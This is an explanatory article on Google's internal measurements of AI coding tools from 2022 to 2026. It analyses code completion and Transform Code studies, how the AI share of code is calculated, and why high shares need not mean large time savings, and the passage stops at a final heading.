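# Google's measurements of AI-assisted software engineering among its own engineers

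## How do Google's engineers work, and what does Google measure?

Google employs tens of thousands of software engineers and builds many of the tools they use. Since 2022 it has published figures on how AI systems that write and edit code affect those engineers' work. Some come from controlled experiments, while others are single sentences from executives, such as chief executive Sundar Pichai's statements about how much of the company's new code comes from AI. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, added an assessment of whether AI had sped up its own research. The figures bear on how much time AI saves people who write software and whether it has begun to speed up the development of AI itself.

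Almost all of this evidence comes from inside Google, often from the teams that built the tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), who ran a randomized trial with 96 engineers, concede in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that they could not fully remove the risk that comes with judging their own team's products. Developers outside Google could not take part because they have no access to the tools, and intellectual property concerns made it difficult to hand the work to an outside firm.

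### One change, from search to submission

Suppose an engineer has to change a service so that it records how long each request takes. The service's code is in Google's monorepo, the single shared repository that holds most of the company's code. In January 2015, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, the monorepo already contained about two billion lines in nine million source files, and 95% of Google's developers used it. No engineer can know more than a small fraction of this code, so engineers tend to start by searching it.

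The engineer finds the service in Code Search, a browser for the whole repository, and reads how neighbouring services write their logs. To edit anything, the engineer needs a workspace, a private view of the repository that includes the engineer's own edits. Even before the first edit, the engineer can use Cider Chat, an AI assistant inside Google's editor. It answers questions about code and explains errors, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

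Google's engineers edit code in Cider V, Google's variant of Microsoft's VS Code editor. Its code completion suggests how to continue the code at the cursor, in light grey text that the engineer accepts with the tab key. Older completion tools apply the rules of the programming language and typically offer one word or symbol at a time. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a version that adds a language model and can finish a line or several lines. Cider V also has Smart Paste, which adjusts pasted code to fit the code around it (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), and Transform Code, which takes a short written instruction, such as "add tests", and proposes an edit to the selected code. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) say they intend Transform Code for small changes,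 not complete implementations.

Next the engineer builds the code, which means turning it into something that can run. A build at Google also automatically checks for common mistakes, and build errors block submission. Johnston and Tang (2024), in *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, describe an AI feature that offers a repair through a button in the editor when a build fails. The engineer can preview the repair, then apply or discard it. Once the build succeeds, the engineer runs the tests, and usually something fails and the loop starts over. Maniatis and Tarlow (2023), in *Large sequence models for software development activities*, stress how small these steps are. Their method, DIDACT, trains models on records of such steps, and Johnston and Tang used it for the build repairs.

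When the tests pass, the engineer uploads the edits as a changelist (CL), a set of edits reviewed together, like a pull request. The review takes place in a tool called Critique. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs explain in *Critique* that each upload triggers automatic analyzers, and that requesting a review triggers more checks. The tests are part of this later round because running them on every upload would take too much computing power. Reviewers then leave comments, and the engineer must change the code or reply for each comment they mark as unresolved.

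Google's book on its engineering practices lists three approvals that a change needs. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable ("looks good to me"), an owner of that part of the repository agrees that the code belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks the style. One reviewer often gives all three. If the change's author owns the directory and holds the qualification, the change needs only the first approval. Even so, it can go through several rounds of review over several days.

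Code review takes up working time as well as waiting time. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) reports that the author of a change actively works on it for about 60 minutes on average between requesting review and submitting. Frömmgen and Kharatyan used AI to propose edits that address reviewers' comments. Another tool, AutoCommenter, assesses whether code follows good coding practice. The paper on AutoCommenter, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024), reports that tens of thousands of changes go through review every day.

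After approval, the engineer submits the change. The automatic checks run again, and the change then enters the repository, where every other developer can see it immediately. *What Breaks Google?*, a presentation by Google's testing researchers, describes more comprehensive tests that run in batches after submission, and automated programs that find the change responsible when something breaks.

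Most of the AI features so far help with one step. A coding agent is an AI system that can repeatedly edit code, run tools such as builds and tests, and react to the results by itself before a person looks at the work. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Pichai called Google's workflow "truly agentic" in April 2026. Google says human developers still review what the AI generates, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

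### Counts of use and measures of speed

Nearly every step of this process leaves a log entry. Each save stores a snapshot of the code, and each build stores its error messages. Holtz, Smith and colleagues joined the logs of dozens of tools, including those for email and meeting schedules, and checked the resulting measures against diary studies (*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, 2020). Google can therefore use logs to measure how long much of the work takes.

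Some of the published numbers measure only how much engineers use AI. The acceptance rate is the fraction of displayed AI suggestions that engineers accept. An unaccepted suggestion lowers the rate only if it stayed on the screen for about 750 milliseconds, since an engineer who types past a briefer one has not really rejected it. The AI share of code is the fraction of new code that Google attributes to AI, and its definition varies between the company's statements. Other numbers count the engineers who use AI. Addy Osmani of Google said in an April 2026 post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week. Android Authority reported in 2026 that Google was tracking who uses its internal AI coding tools and requiring their use for certain tasks, which raises the count whether or not engineers finish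 their work sooner.

Acceptance rate and AI share don't measure time. If an engineer accepts a suggestion that would have taken ten seconds to type, then spends fifteen seconds reading it and another ten correcting it, both metrics rise even though the engineer has lost fifteen seconds. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) observe that code authors increasingly act as reviewers of suggestions, and that the tool's benefits have to make up for the effort of reviewing. Tabachnyk and colleagues report good numbers of this kind for their own features, but they call acceptance rate and AI share "proxy" metrics and add that real shifts in productivity are harder to measure.

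The measures of speed differ mainly in how much of the work on a change they cover. Coding iteration time, which Tabachnyk and Nikolov used in 2022, is the time from one build or test to the next. It covers a single turn of the inner loop and doesn't measure how many turns a change needs. Time on task is the time an engineer takes to finish an assigned piece of work. In the 96-engineer trial, it included searching for code, typing and debugging, but not review, because the task ended when the tests passed.

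For everyday work, Google measures an author's time before and after the review request separately. Active coding time per changelist covers the hands-on work before the request, and shepherding time covers the author's work after it, such as answering comments. Both measures count time spent working rather than elapsed days, so a change that waits two days in a reviewer's queue adds almost nothing to either.

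Changelists per week (or per month, in some papers) is the broadest of these measures, because a change counts only after it clears every step, including queues. It measures speed as output per unit of time. However, a changelist can be one line or a thousand, so an engineer who splits a large edit into three small ones triples the count with the same work. Tabachnyk and colleagues try to adjust for this using the size of each developer's changelists beforehand.

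A code migration is a systematic change across a large codebase, such as replacing an old data type. Often no second team does the same migration by hand, so Google estimates the labour saved by comparing the time the project took with AI to a judgment of how long it would have taken without. LinearB, a company that sells software to engineering managers, summarises Google's migration research using this estimate and the share of changes that AI generated. The estimate is about speed, but the logs supply at most the time taken with AI, and the time without AI is someone's opinion, which may be well informed.

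### Control groups, random assignment and confidence intervals

Engineers who use an AI tool a lot may submit more changes than engineers who don't. The tool could be the reason, or engineers who are writing a new feature could be both submitting more changes and using the tool more than colleagues who are planning. A simple before-and-after comparison has a similar problem, because other tools improve and deadlines change in the meantime.

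A control group, people who work without the tool over the same period, accounts for changes that affect everyone, but the two groups may still differ in other ways. Assigning the tool at random makes the groups similar on average in seniority, habits and type of project, as well as in traits that nobody recorded. Johnston and Tang gave AI build repairs to a random half of all Google developers, withheld them from the other half, and compared the two groups after 11 weeks. Software companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test.

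An A/B test withholds the tool from half the people. Tabachnyk and colleagues wanted to see effects over many months and did not want to run such a test for that long, so they compared about 36,000 developers who took up Transform Code during 2024 with about 18,000 who did not. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If adopters went from 10 changelists a month to 12 while the others went from 8 to 9, the tool's estimated effect would be one extra changelist a month, the adopters' gain of two minus the others' gain of one. They also adjusted for role, region, seniority and other recorded traits. They could not rule out that people adopted the tool just as they moved from planning to coding, which would raise their output anyway.

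Even in a fair comparison, a few slow engineers or one awkward bug can shift an average by chance, especially in small groups. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the Transform Code study, the estimated rise in changelists per month was 17.5%, with a 95% interval from 15.9% to 19.0%. When an interval includes zero, as it does for the main adjusted estimate in the 96-engineer trial, the data are compatible with no effect.

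Tabachnyk and Nikolov used a 90% confidence level in 2022, which is looser than 95%. If a tool had no effect, about one test in ten would still seem to show one at 90%, compared with one in twenty at 95%.

A narrow interval doesn't show that a comparison is fair, because its width reflects the number of people and how much they vary. The Transform Code study has a narrow interval but its comparison is open to doubt, while the trial by Paradis and colleagues used random assignment but has a very wide interval.

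### From time saved to speed

Many of Google's results are reductions in time, and it is easy to misread them as increases in speed. The speed factor is the old time divided by the new time. If a task used to take time T and AI cuts that by a fraction r, the new time is (1 − r)T, and so

speed factor = T / ((1 − r)T) = 1/(1 − r).

An engineer who takes 6% less time on a task works 1/0.94, or about 1.06, times as fast. A 21% reduction gives 1/0.79, or about 1.27, and a 50% reduction gives 2. For small savings, the percentage of time saved is close to the percentage gain in speed, but the gain soon becomes much larger, and 80% less time means five times the speed. Conversely, working s times as fast saves a fraction r = 1 − 1/s of the time, so a job done six times as fast takes about 83% less time.

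Even careful papers use "faster" without distinguishing time saved from speed gained. Paradis and colleagues write that AI made developers about 21% faster, but their formula gives a 21% cut in time, which is a 27% gain in speed. Changelists per week is already a rate, so a 2% rise is a factor of 1.02. In every case, the factor applies only to the part of the work that was measured.

### The main publications, 2022 to 2026

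Google has made several statements about the share of its code that comes from AI. The table uses The Decoder's dates for these statements, and it also includes a 2025 paper on code migrations by Nikolov and colleagues.

| Date | Publication | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | Coding iteration time; acceptance rate; AI share of code |
| May 2023 | Frömmgen and Kharatyan | Active shepherding time |
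| April 2024 | Johnston and Tang | Active coding time and shepherding time per changelist; changelists per week |
| June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk | Acceptance rate; AI share of code |
| October 2024 | Paradis and colleagues | Time on task |
| October 2024, autumn 2025, April 2026 | Google's public statements, in The Decoder | AI share of code |
| January 2025 | Nikolov and colleagues | AI share of migration changes; estimated labour saved |
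| September 2025 | *Reading Between the Lines* | Sentiment in engineers' prompts |
| October 2025 | Nguyen and colleagues | Acceptance rate; AI share of code |
| January 2026 | Tabachnyk and colleagues | Acceptance rate; AI share of code; changelists per month; active coding time per changelist; length of searches outside the editor |
| October 2026 | Google DeepMind's assessment of its research | End-to-end acceleration (the rate of progress of the whole research process) |

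## How much time did early code completion save?

In July 2022 Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported that AI code completion had cut coding iteration time, the time between builds or tests, by 6%. Other companies already had such tools. Although there was evidence that programmers accepted the suggestions and felt more productive, Tabachnyk and Nikolov still considered the actual effect on productivity an open question.

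### A language model and a rule-based engine

Google's system combined a rule-based semantic engine with a newer program, a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The semantic engine is a traditional completion tool, a kind that typically predicts only one token (roughly, a word or symbol) at a time. But it works with the whole repository, so it can look up which functions exist and what inputs each accepts. The Transformer can write the rest of a line, but its input is only the 1,000 to 2,000 tokens around the cursor, so it can produce a plausible call to a function that doesn't exist.

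The Transformer was small even for 2022, with about 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). PaLM, a general language model that Google described in the same year, had 540 billion (Dean, 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*). Tabachnyk and Nikolov chose the size as a compromise between accuracy, speed and computing cost. They trained the model on the monorepo by hiding the rest of a line and some of the lines after it, so that the input resembled code that someone was still writing. One model covered eight languages (C++, Java, Python, Go, TypeScript, Kotlin, Dart and Proto, a format for describing data) and did at least as well in each as a separate model would have.

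As the engineer types, the editor queries the engine and the model at the same time. The engine returns a list of possible next tokens for a drop-down menu. The model predicts up to the end of the line, but the system uses only the first token of each prediction for the menu. It takes the model's three best suggestions that also appear in the engine's list and moves them to the top. This adds no delay, because the model typically responds in about 40 milliseconds and the engine is usually slower. Of the menu items that engineers accepted, 28% ranked higher than they would have without the model and 0.4% ranked lower. Engineers also typed over 10% fewer characters before accepting an item.

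The model's longer suggestions appear in grey text in the code itself. Before they appear, the engine checks that the objects in them exist, that each function call has the right number of arguments, and that the values are of the right type. The system drops any suggestion that fails. All of this has to happen within 100 milliseconds, so the engine uses stored outlines of the code's structure instead of compiling the code. For suggestions of several lines, the system runs the single-line model repeatedly and uses a learned threshold to decide whether to attempt another line.

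About 8% of the model's suggestions in Go had compile errors, and the checks caught 80% of those. Over the first six weeks with checks, the acceptance rate for single-line completions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without checks. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that increased trust explains the difference.

If Go is typical, filtering alone can't explain the rise in acceptance rate. The checks remove about 6.4% of Go suggestions, so even if engineers would have rejected all of them, removing them would raise the acceptance rate by only about 7%. Trust is a reasonable guess for the rest of the rise, since people who keep getting broken code stop reading the suggestions. But the comparison was between programming languages, which may also differ in who uses them and how well the model predicts them.

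### What the 2022 comparison found

More than 10,000 engineers used the system over three months, and Google compared them with a control group. The 6% reduction applies to engineers who saw single-line completions. Google also recorded how engineers used the two kinds of completion.

| | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | more than 10,000 | more than 5,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 34% |
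| Average length of an accepted suggestion | 21 characters | 73 characters |
| AI share of code | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Together, the two kinds of completion supplied a little over 3% of new code, measured in characters. An acceptance rate of 25% was not unusual. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's engineers accepted 22% of the suggestions from a similar tool, measured with the same 750-millisecond rule.

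Tabachnyk and Nikolov don't explain how Google chose the control group, whereas Johnston and Tang say they randomized access to their build repairs. Google may well have assigned engineers at random for completion too, but if engineers chose for themselves whether to use it, the 6% may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

Google also gave no confidence interval, saying only that the result holds at the 90% confidence level. If it barely passed that test, a symmetric interval would run from slightly above zero to almost 12%. Dean repeated the 6% in January 2023 without mentioning the confidence level or the control group, which made the result sound firmer than it was.

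It is also a little odd that a tool that wrote 2.6% of the code should save 6% of the time. Even if engineers only typed between builds, typing 2.6% fewer characters would save only about 2.6% of the time. Pasted code may explain some of the gap, since it takes almost no time to add and could make up much of the total. The better menu may have helped as well. Completion may also save engineers from looking things up, because when the editor fills in a function call with all its arguments, they don't have to read how the function works.

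If that were the main reason, engineers would probably have made fewer context switches, which are moves from one tool or task to another. The original post reported such a drop, but Google removed the statement on 6 September 2022 because it could not confirm the drop with statistical significance. The drop may still have been real, but the study provides no evidence for it.

### Why a shorter iteration is not a faster feature

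Tabachnyk and Nikolov report a 6% cut in the length of coding iterations but not how many iterations engineers needed, so their figure doesn't show whether total coding time fell. Suppose a feature takes ten iterations of 20 minutes each, or 200 minutes of coding. A 6% cut brings each iteration down to 18.8 minutes and the total to 188. If the engineer now needs an eleventh iteration, perhaps because an accepted suggestion contained a bug, the total comes to about 207 minutes, more than before. Total coding time is the number of iterations multiplied by their average length, so the saving disappears once the number of iterations rises by 1/0.94 − 1, or about 6.4%.

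The measure can also err in the other direction. If completion prevents a mistake that would have broken a build, the engineer skips a short iteration of perhaps a minute. The work gets done sooner, but the average length of the remaining iterations goes up.

Engineers change how often they build when their tools change. DX's *build times and developer productivity* summarizes an experiment by the Google researchers Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green, in which 15% of developers got faster build machines without being told. The median developer's builds became only a few seconds quicker. Nothing else changed for two months, but in the third month these developers ran one more build a week on average, submitted 24 more lines of code, and finished small and medium changes with 11% less active coding time. The extra builds went along with faster work here, but time between builds would also fall if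 people built more often out of habit, without finishing more code. The two-month delay is also a reason for caution about studies as short as the 2022 one, which may have ended before habits settled.

Outside Google, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted completed tasks instead. They pooled randomized experiments on a code completion tool at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The 26% estimate is much larger than Google's 6%, but the tool and the outcome were both different, so it doesn't show that Google's figure was too low. Paradis and colleagues later tested code completion at Google as one of three AI tools, in a trial that timed a whole task.

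### Where help gets lost

By 2026 Google had spent several more years on completion and had added Transform Code, which edits code according to a written instruction. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe this work with an "opportunity funnel" that Chandra and Tabachnyk had already used in 2024. The funnel starts with all the moments when AI could help an engineer and ends with the suggestions that engineers apply. An opportunity is lost if the model isn't confident enough to suggest anything or responds too late, or if the engineer doesn't notice the suggestion, finds it poor, or needs too much effort to review it.

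These losses compound. If 80% of opportunities passed each of those five stages, only about a third (0.8 to the fifth power) would pass all five. A better model helps at some stages but can hurt at others, because better models tend to be larger and slower.

When Google moved completion to a larger model, it had to keep the model fast. Tabachnyk and colleagues limited its input to 8,000 tokens and its output to 128. They also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the larger one checks them all at once. The training data came from keystroke-by-keystroke records of how Google's engineers edit code. The team aimed to raise the AI share of code while holding the acceptance rate steady, since a drop would be a sign of worse suggestions and more annoyed engineers.

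Every keystroke changes the model's input, so when an engineer typed quickly, a suggestion could be out of date by the time it arrived, even if the engineer was typing exactly what the model had predicted. Suggestions could also change from one keystroke to the next. An engineer who typed "B" might see "Build()", then type "u" and see "Bundle()" instead. Google's solution was a cache of recent suggestions, which the system adapts to new input. If "Build()" is in the cache and the engineer has typed "Bu", the system offers "ild()" without asking the model again. Otherwise, the request goes to the model, but it has to wait if two others from that engineer are already running. If the engineer keeps typing while it waits, the system cancels it.

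The cache served 35% of requests. Median latency, the delay before a suggestion appears, fell by only 9%, but the acceptance rate rose by 17% and the AI share of code by 41%, both relative to their earlier levels. Showing more suggestions usually lowers the fraction that people accept, and Tabachnyk and colleagues note that it is unusual for both to rise. They don't report the size or length of the experiment.

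They then worked on the model's input. The system now collects the engineer's recent edits in all open files, followed by passages that share words with the code around the cursor. The matching ignores capitalization and splits names into words, so a function called ComputeAnnualBalance matches a variable called annual_balance. The system adds each passage along with the headings of its function or class, even if those are far away in the file.

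Google tested a longer input in a two-week A/B experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group. The acceptance rate rose by 5% and the AI share of code by 11%, but median latency rose by 46% and engineers saw 5% fewer suggestions. If these are all relative changes, engineers accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the larger AI share must have come mostly from longer suggestions. The change improved Google's chosen metric, but the experiment doesn't show whether engineers finished their work sooner.

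By March 2025 engineers accepted 45% of completions, and the average accepted one was 62 characters long, about three times the length of a single-line completion in 2022. The AI share of code had grown several-fold. Tabachnyk and colleagues don't update the 6% figure. Completion is turned on automatically for everyone, so they had no gradual adoption to study, and they estimated the effect on engineers' output only for Transform Code.

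### Getting engineers to use Transform Code

Engineers have to call up Transform Code deliberately, which is a handicap because features that people must remember to use had failed to spread at Google, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024). Tabachnyk and colleagues learned from user studies that engineers often find the feature useful just after selecting some code, so they added a small floating button beside the selection. In an A/B experiment that ran for about a month with over 10,000 engineers per group, the button raised the number of engineers who sent at least one prompt by 64% and the total number of prompts by 40%. This implies about 15% fewer prompts per user, possibly because many of the new users tried the feature only once or twice.

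Engineers also spend time reviewing the result. The editor used to highlight whole blocks of code, including unchanged lines, and showed a moved line as one deletion and one addition. The new display marks only the edited lines and labels moved ones as moved. In a similar A/B experiment, engineers using it spent 7% less time on review and accepted 2.2% more suggestions, or 4.5% more when the edit was longer than 133 characters. The 7% is the only direct measure of time among these experiments, and it covers only review time.

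The model made unwanted edits because Google had trained it on finished code that had passed review, while the code in an engineer's editor is half-written. It corrected typos that nobody had asked about and deleted unfinished code that the engineer still needed. Google asked volunteers who had rejected a suggestion to record the edit they had wanted, and then removed bad examples by hand. Training on only about 400 of these corrections raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 63% in an A/B experiment. In a separate test on saved examples, the number of edits to unrelated files fell from 13 to zero. Google also trained the model on about 200 examples of conversation so that it could handle follow-up requests, but this slightly lowered the acceptance rate. Engineers can now choose between the two models.

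After these changes, engineers accepted 68% of Transform Code's suggestions. They each sent it about 11 prompts a week, and a typical prompt was 37 characters long. The number of weekly users doubled within three months.

### More changelists, but no less time on each

The 2024 Transform Code study found 17.5% more changelists per month among adopters. Two other results are harder to interpret. Investigation sessions, in which engineers leave the editor to search for information, became 3.6% shorter, and active coding time per changelist, adjusted for changelist size, did not change significantly.

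Total coding time is roughly the number of changelists multiplied by the time each one takes. If adopters submitted 17.5% more changelists and spent the same time on each, they spent about 17.5% more time coding. If they had produced the extra changelists in the same hours, the time per changelist would have fallen by about 15%, which a study of some 54,000 developers should have been able to detect. So the tool may have freed time elsewhere that went into coding, or made people keener to code. The extra coding could also come from the move from planning to coding that Tabachnyk and colleagues could not rule out.

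Before adoption, the two groups' output followed similar trends, which is evidence against a lasting difference between them but can't rule out a change of work at the same moment as adoption. When the authors left out developers whose active coding time had changed a lot, they still found an effect of roughly similar size. That counts against the planning explanation, but they don't publish the estimate. The gain was largest in the first two months and smaller, though still positive, afterwards. They suggest the tool's novelty may be the reason, but a burst of coding at the start of a project would produce the same pattern.

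## What does the share of code written by AI mean?

Google's best-known figure about AI and its engineers is the share of code written by AI, which was about 3% in 2022 and 75% in April 2026. In between, the published figure fell from 50% to "more than a quarter" in under five months, probably because the two numbers measure different things.

### Who gave which figure

The first figure, about 3%, came from the 2022 code completion study. In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk, whose team is responsible for Google's editor and code review tools, reported that completion accounted for 50% of code characters, with an acceptance rate of 37%.

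After that, the numbers came from executives. Pichai (2024) told investors on the October earnings call that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In June 2025 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that around 30% of code used AI suggestions "or whatever it is". That August, *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) gave the same figure. Jen Fitzpatrick is the senior vice president for the division where Chandra and Tabachnyk work.

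Pichai said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports that he said this at Cloud Next, Google's conference for cloud customers. Pichai put the share for the previous autumn at 50%.

| Date | Speaker | Share | Wording |
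|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | about 3% | New code in characters, from accepted completions |
| June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk | 50% | "code characters", completed with AI assistance |
| October 2024 | Pichai | over 25% | "all new code at Google is generated by AI" |
| June 2025 | Pichai, on a podcast | about 30% | Code that uses AI suggestions |
| August 2025 | Fitzpatrick | 30% | "AI helps generate 30% of new code written at Google" |
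| Autumn 2025 | Pichai, looking back in April 2026 | 50% | New code |
| April 2026 | Pichai, in Kanchwala | 75% | "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

The June 2024 figure is the most useful of these, because Google published the formula with it.

### The 2024 formula

Chandra and Tabachnyk divide the characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones that engineers type by hand:

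AI share = accepted / (accepted + typed).

Google leaves copied and pasted characters out of the denominator when it calculates the share of code written by AI. Suppose an engineer accepts 400 characters from code completion, types 400 and pastes 200 from another file. The formula gives 400/800, or 50%. If pastes counted as new code, the share would be 400/1,000, or 40%.

One argument for leaving out pasted code is that nobody types it, so completion couldn't have saved anyone the typing. Without pastes, the formula compares the code AI supplied with the code people still had to type. Chandra and Tabachnyk describe the result accurately when they write that AI now completes as many characters as developers type. A reader could easily take the 50% to mean that AI writes half of Google's code, which is a different claim.

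Deletion is a bigger problem because the formula, as published, counts characters when an engineer accepts or types them and has no term for what happens to them later. The table below continues the same example with four versions of what the engineer does next. The last column gives AI's share of the finished code, including pastes.

| Next step | Formula | Finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50% | 40% |
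| Deletes 300 accepted characters | 50% | 14% |
| Deletes 300 accepted characters and types 300 new ones | 36% | 10% |
| Deletes 300 accepted characters and accepts 300 others | 64% | 40% |

In the last row, the engineer threw away most of what AI wrote, and the score went up. Google may correct for this in a way the post doesn't describe. How much this problem matters depends on how often engineers rewrite AI code they have accepted, which Chandra and Tabachnyk don't report.

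The acceptance rate explains little of the growth since 2022. Engineers then accepted 25% of single-line completions and 34% of longer ones, so the later rate of 37% is at most one and a half times as high. Meanwhile, the number of characters they accepted for each one they typed rose about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.03 to 1, if both studies counted in the same way. If the 2022 study counted pastes as new code, the true rise is smaller. Most of the increase must therefore have come from offering more suggestions, or longer ones, to more people. Chandra and Tabachnyk credit larger models, better selection of the code given to the model as input, and training on logs of what engineers accepted, rejected and corrected.

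### Why 50% could come before 25%

The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since 50% is more than a quarter, but a chief executive who could have told investors "half" would presumably have done so.

If engineers accept as many characters from AI as they type, pasted code alone could explain the gap only if it made up half of new code, which would lower AI's share to 25%. Deletion alone could explain it only if engineers removed two thirds of the accepted characters and none of the typed ones. Together, the two could explain it with less of each. Suppose the engineer with 400 accepted, 400 typed and 200 pasted characters deletes half of the accepted ones before the change enters the repository. AI then wrote 200 of the remaining 800 characters, or 25%.

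The two figures may also cover different people. Chandra and Tabachnyk measured typing and accepted suggestions, which the editor can log, whereas Pichai spoke of all new code at Google, which would include code from engineers who use other editors or don't use completion. Google hasn't said which explanation is right. A fall in AI's contribution is the least likely, because the share in Chandra and Tabachnyk's chart was still rising in June.

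News reports avoid the problem by leaving figures out. A Semafor report and Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* both give the series as 25%, 50% and 75%. They reasonably omit the 50% from June 2024, but they also omit the 30% from August 2025. If that figure is included, the share rose by about five percentage points in the ten months to August 2025 and then by 20 points in the few months to autumn 2025. Coding agents may have spread through the company that quickly, or Google may have changed what it counted, perhaps by including the agents' code for the first time. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so their rate of increase isn't a measure of how fast AI took over the work.

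Google executives use different verbs to describe AI's role in writing code. Code that AI "helps generate" could include a function in which the engineer accepted one line from AI and wrote the other nine. AI's share of that function is 100% if Google counts the whole function and 10% if it counts lines.

### Counting an agent's code

The 2024 formula suits code that a person writes in an editor, which can log every keystroke and accepted suggestion. A coding agent edits files directly. It may write a function, run the tests and rewrite the function twice before handing it to an engineer, so whoever measures the share has to decide whether to count the function once or three times.

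Google has disclosed very little about how it measures the share of code written by AI. As Jacobs and EconoTimes report it, the April 2026 statement's one condition is that engineers approve the code. This suggests that Google counts code that has passed review and not an agent's discarded drafts, but neither report gives a formula or a unit. The reports also don't explain how Google counts an agent's code that an engineer corrects by hand, or an engineer's code that an agent corrects.

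The share could depend on how Google counts text that an agent copies. In the earlier example, the engineer pasted 200 characters, which the 2024 formula ignored. Suppose an agent copies the same 200 characters from the same file instead. If Google counts them as the agent's work, AI accounts for 600 of the 1,000 characters, and the share rises from 50% to 60%, although the finished code is identical.

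Mechanical edits could have a larger effect. Renaming a function that thousands of files use changes thousands of lines, and engineers have long written scripts for such jobs. If an agent makes the edits and Google counts every changed line as new, an afternoon of renaming can count for more than weeks of careful programming. Pichai's example of agentic work in April was a migration, which he said took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier.

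Other companies' figures don't help in working out Google's rule, because they count different things. Jacobs reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. The share of changes that agents assist with can be far higher than the share of code they write. For example, if ten changes have 100 lines each and agents write ten lines in each of five changes, they have assisted with 50% of the changes and written 5% of the code.

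EconoTimes compares Google's 75% with a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Its 979 respondents estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. This measure is looser than Google's, and it relies on personal estimates from people who had all used AI at work in the past year. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging such numbers into a figure for the industry.

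### Why a high share can save little time

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending four of them typing code and the rest reading code, tracking down bugs, reviewing colleagues' changes and sitting in meetings. If AI does 75% of the typing, it saves three hours. If the engineer then spends an hour and a half reading what AI wrote, the net saving is an hour and a half, or just under 4% of the week, which is a speed factor of 1.04. Even if AI wrote all the code and nobody read it, the time saved on typing would be at most 10% of the week.

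The four hours are only an assumption, and AI can save more than typing time. It seems to have done so in 2022, when a share of about 3% came with a 6% cut in coding iteration time. But the saving can't have kept growing in proportion to the share. If it had, the rise from 3% to 50% would have cut iteration time by over 90% by June 2024, making iterations about 16 times as fast.

Engineers also spend time reading the suggestions they reject. At an acceptance rate of 37%, an engineer sees about 2.7 suggestions for each one accepted. If each takes a second and a half to read, that is four seconds of reading per accepted suggestion. Someone who types four characters a second needs five seconds to type a 20-character suggestion, so each accepted suggestion of that length saves about one second. Longer suggestions would save more, provided that they are right and don't take much longer to check.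 Chandra and Tabachnyk set targets for the acceptance rate to limit the number of useless suggestions, but that rate doesn't measure the time saved.

The share can also rise because AI writes code that nobody would have written otherwise. Suppose engineers type 1,000 lines a week and AI writes another 1,000, for a share of 50%. If the total stays at 2,000 lines and the share rises to 75%, AI writes 1,500 lines and engineers type 500, half as many as before. But the share also reaches 75% if engineers keep typing 1,000 lines and AI writes 3,000. In that case, engineers type as much as before, and there are 2,000 more lines to review each week.

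Those extra lines raise the share by the same amount whether they are useful or padding. They may be tests, which engineers often skip because writing them is tedious. A service with thorough tests breaks less often, so AI would have improved the software without saving time, at least at first. The lines may also be padding, if AI writes 300 lines for something an engineer would have done in 100.

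Pressure to use the tools could raise the share of code counted as AI-written further. Google has tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases, according to Jacobs. An engineer who wants to look enthusiastic can accept a suggestion and then rewrite it, and the 2024 formula would still count the accepted text.

Google's estimated gain in speed is much smaller than the share of code written by AI. In the post that gave the 30% share, Fitzpatrick put the estimated gain in engineering velocity at 10%, and attributed it to AI's help with reviews, testing and migrations as well as writing code. The post doesn't explain how Google made the estimate. A 10% gain in speed corresponds to about 9% less time for the same work.

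Outside Google, a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, EconoTimes reports. The study covered 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up in February 2026, METR saw tentative signs that newer tools made the work faster, but it had trouble measuring the effect, partly because developers ran several agents at once, which made their time records unreliable. The original study was small and its tools are now old, but it is still a clear case of developers finishing later even though AI wrote code for them.

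### What Pichai wants to count instead

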